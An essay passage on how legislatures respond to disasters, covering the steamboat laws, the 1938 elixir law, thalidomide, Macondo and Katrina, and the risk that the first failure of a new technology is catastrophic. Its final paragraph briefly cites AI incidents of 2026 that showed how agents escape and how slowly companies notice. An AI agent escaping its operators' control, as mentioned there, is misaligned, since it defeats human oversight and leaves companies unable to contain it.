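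Legislators may respond to one disaster in ways that weaken preparation for the next. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the federal government rebuilt much of its emergency management around terrorism. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of Birkland's later work, this shift contributed to the loss of capacity seen during Hurricane Katrina four years later.

Governments also often respond by reorganizing agencies, because doing so is visible and fairly quick. According to an essay on RegBlog, this works only when the agency's structure caused the problem. Sometimes the cause is poor leadership, and sometimes the activity is inherently dangerous and only a ban would remove the risk. After Macondo, the government separated safety inspection from leasing. That addressed a real conflict of interest, but rules on cement and pressure tests would have been missing under either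 arrangement.

Still, haste is not a reliable sign of a bad law. Congress passed the steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852 within weeks of a disaster, yet the 1852 law worked far better. A Senate committee had proposed several of its main ideas 12 years earlier. The new-drug clause of 1938 is stronger evidence that a quick law can be a good one, because Copeland introduced it within weeks of the elixir deaths and it dealt with exactly what had gone wrong. But the elixir case was unusually simple, since anybody could see that someone should have tested the solvent.

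When the facts are more complicated, good investigators can establish them sooner. *Policy Shock* recommends standing expert agencies that find the causes of a crisis and propose remedies. Balleisen gives the National Transportation Safety Board and its Dutch counterpart as models, and says such a body needs independence, enough money and legal powers to investigate, and a way to track what happens to its recommendations. This idea has limits. After the West explosion, the Chemical Safety Board, which is roughly this kind of agency, could not establish what started the fire and had no power to make Congress act.

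A disaster can also protect a law long after it passes. *New Rules for New Drugs* describes how the image of Frances Kelsey saving American children sustained the whole system of drug regulation from 1962 until the AIDS crisis, when patients began dying while they waited for treatments. That image also protected the effectiveness rule, although the thalidomide case had not been about effectiveness. For about 20 years, it was hard to propose faster approval without seeming to have forgotten the danger to children.

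### When the first disaster may be too large

Many people can die if rules come only after disasters. Suppose that each disaster of a certain kind has a one-in-four chance of leading to a binding rule. On average, it will take four disasters to get the rule. If each kills 105 people, as the elixir did, about 420 people will die. If each kills 100,000, 400,000 will die. Deadlier disasters are presumably more likely to lead to a rule, but even if every disaster led to one, the first would still have to happen.

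Several of the theories also assume that disasters repeat. In Balleisen's account, a series of crises refines policy ideas. Scholars Strategy Network describes Birkland's model of learning as relying on experience from earlier events. Steamboats provided that experience, with well over 100 explosions on the western rivers between the laws of 1838 and 1852. If a technology's first serious failure is also its worst, there would be no earlier failures to learn from.

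For any hazard, there is a range of events bad enough to make legislators act but small enough to recover from. For drugs the range is wide, and the elixir fell inside it. Three Mile Island did too, because it frightened the public but harmed hardly anyone. Nobody can ensure that an accident falls in that range. The AI incidents of 2026 seem to have fallen below it. They gave Congress useful evidence about how agents escape and how slowly companies notice, but they left no one like Maise Nidiffer, who wrote to the president after the elixir killed her daughter.
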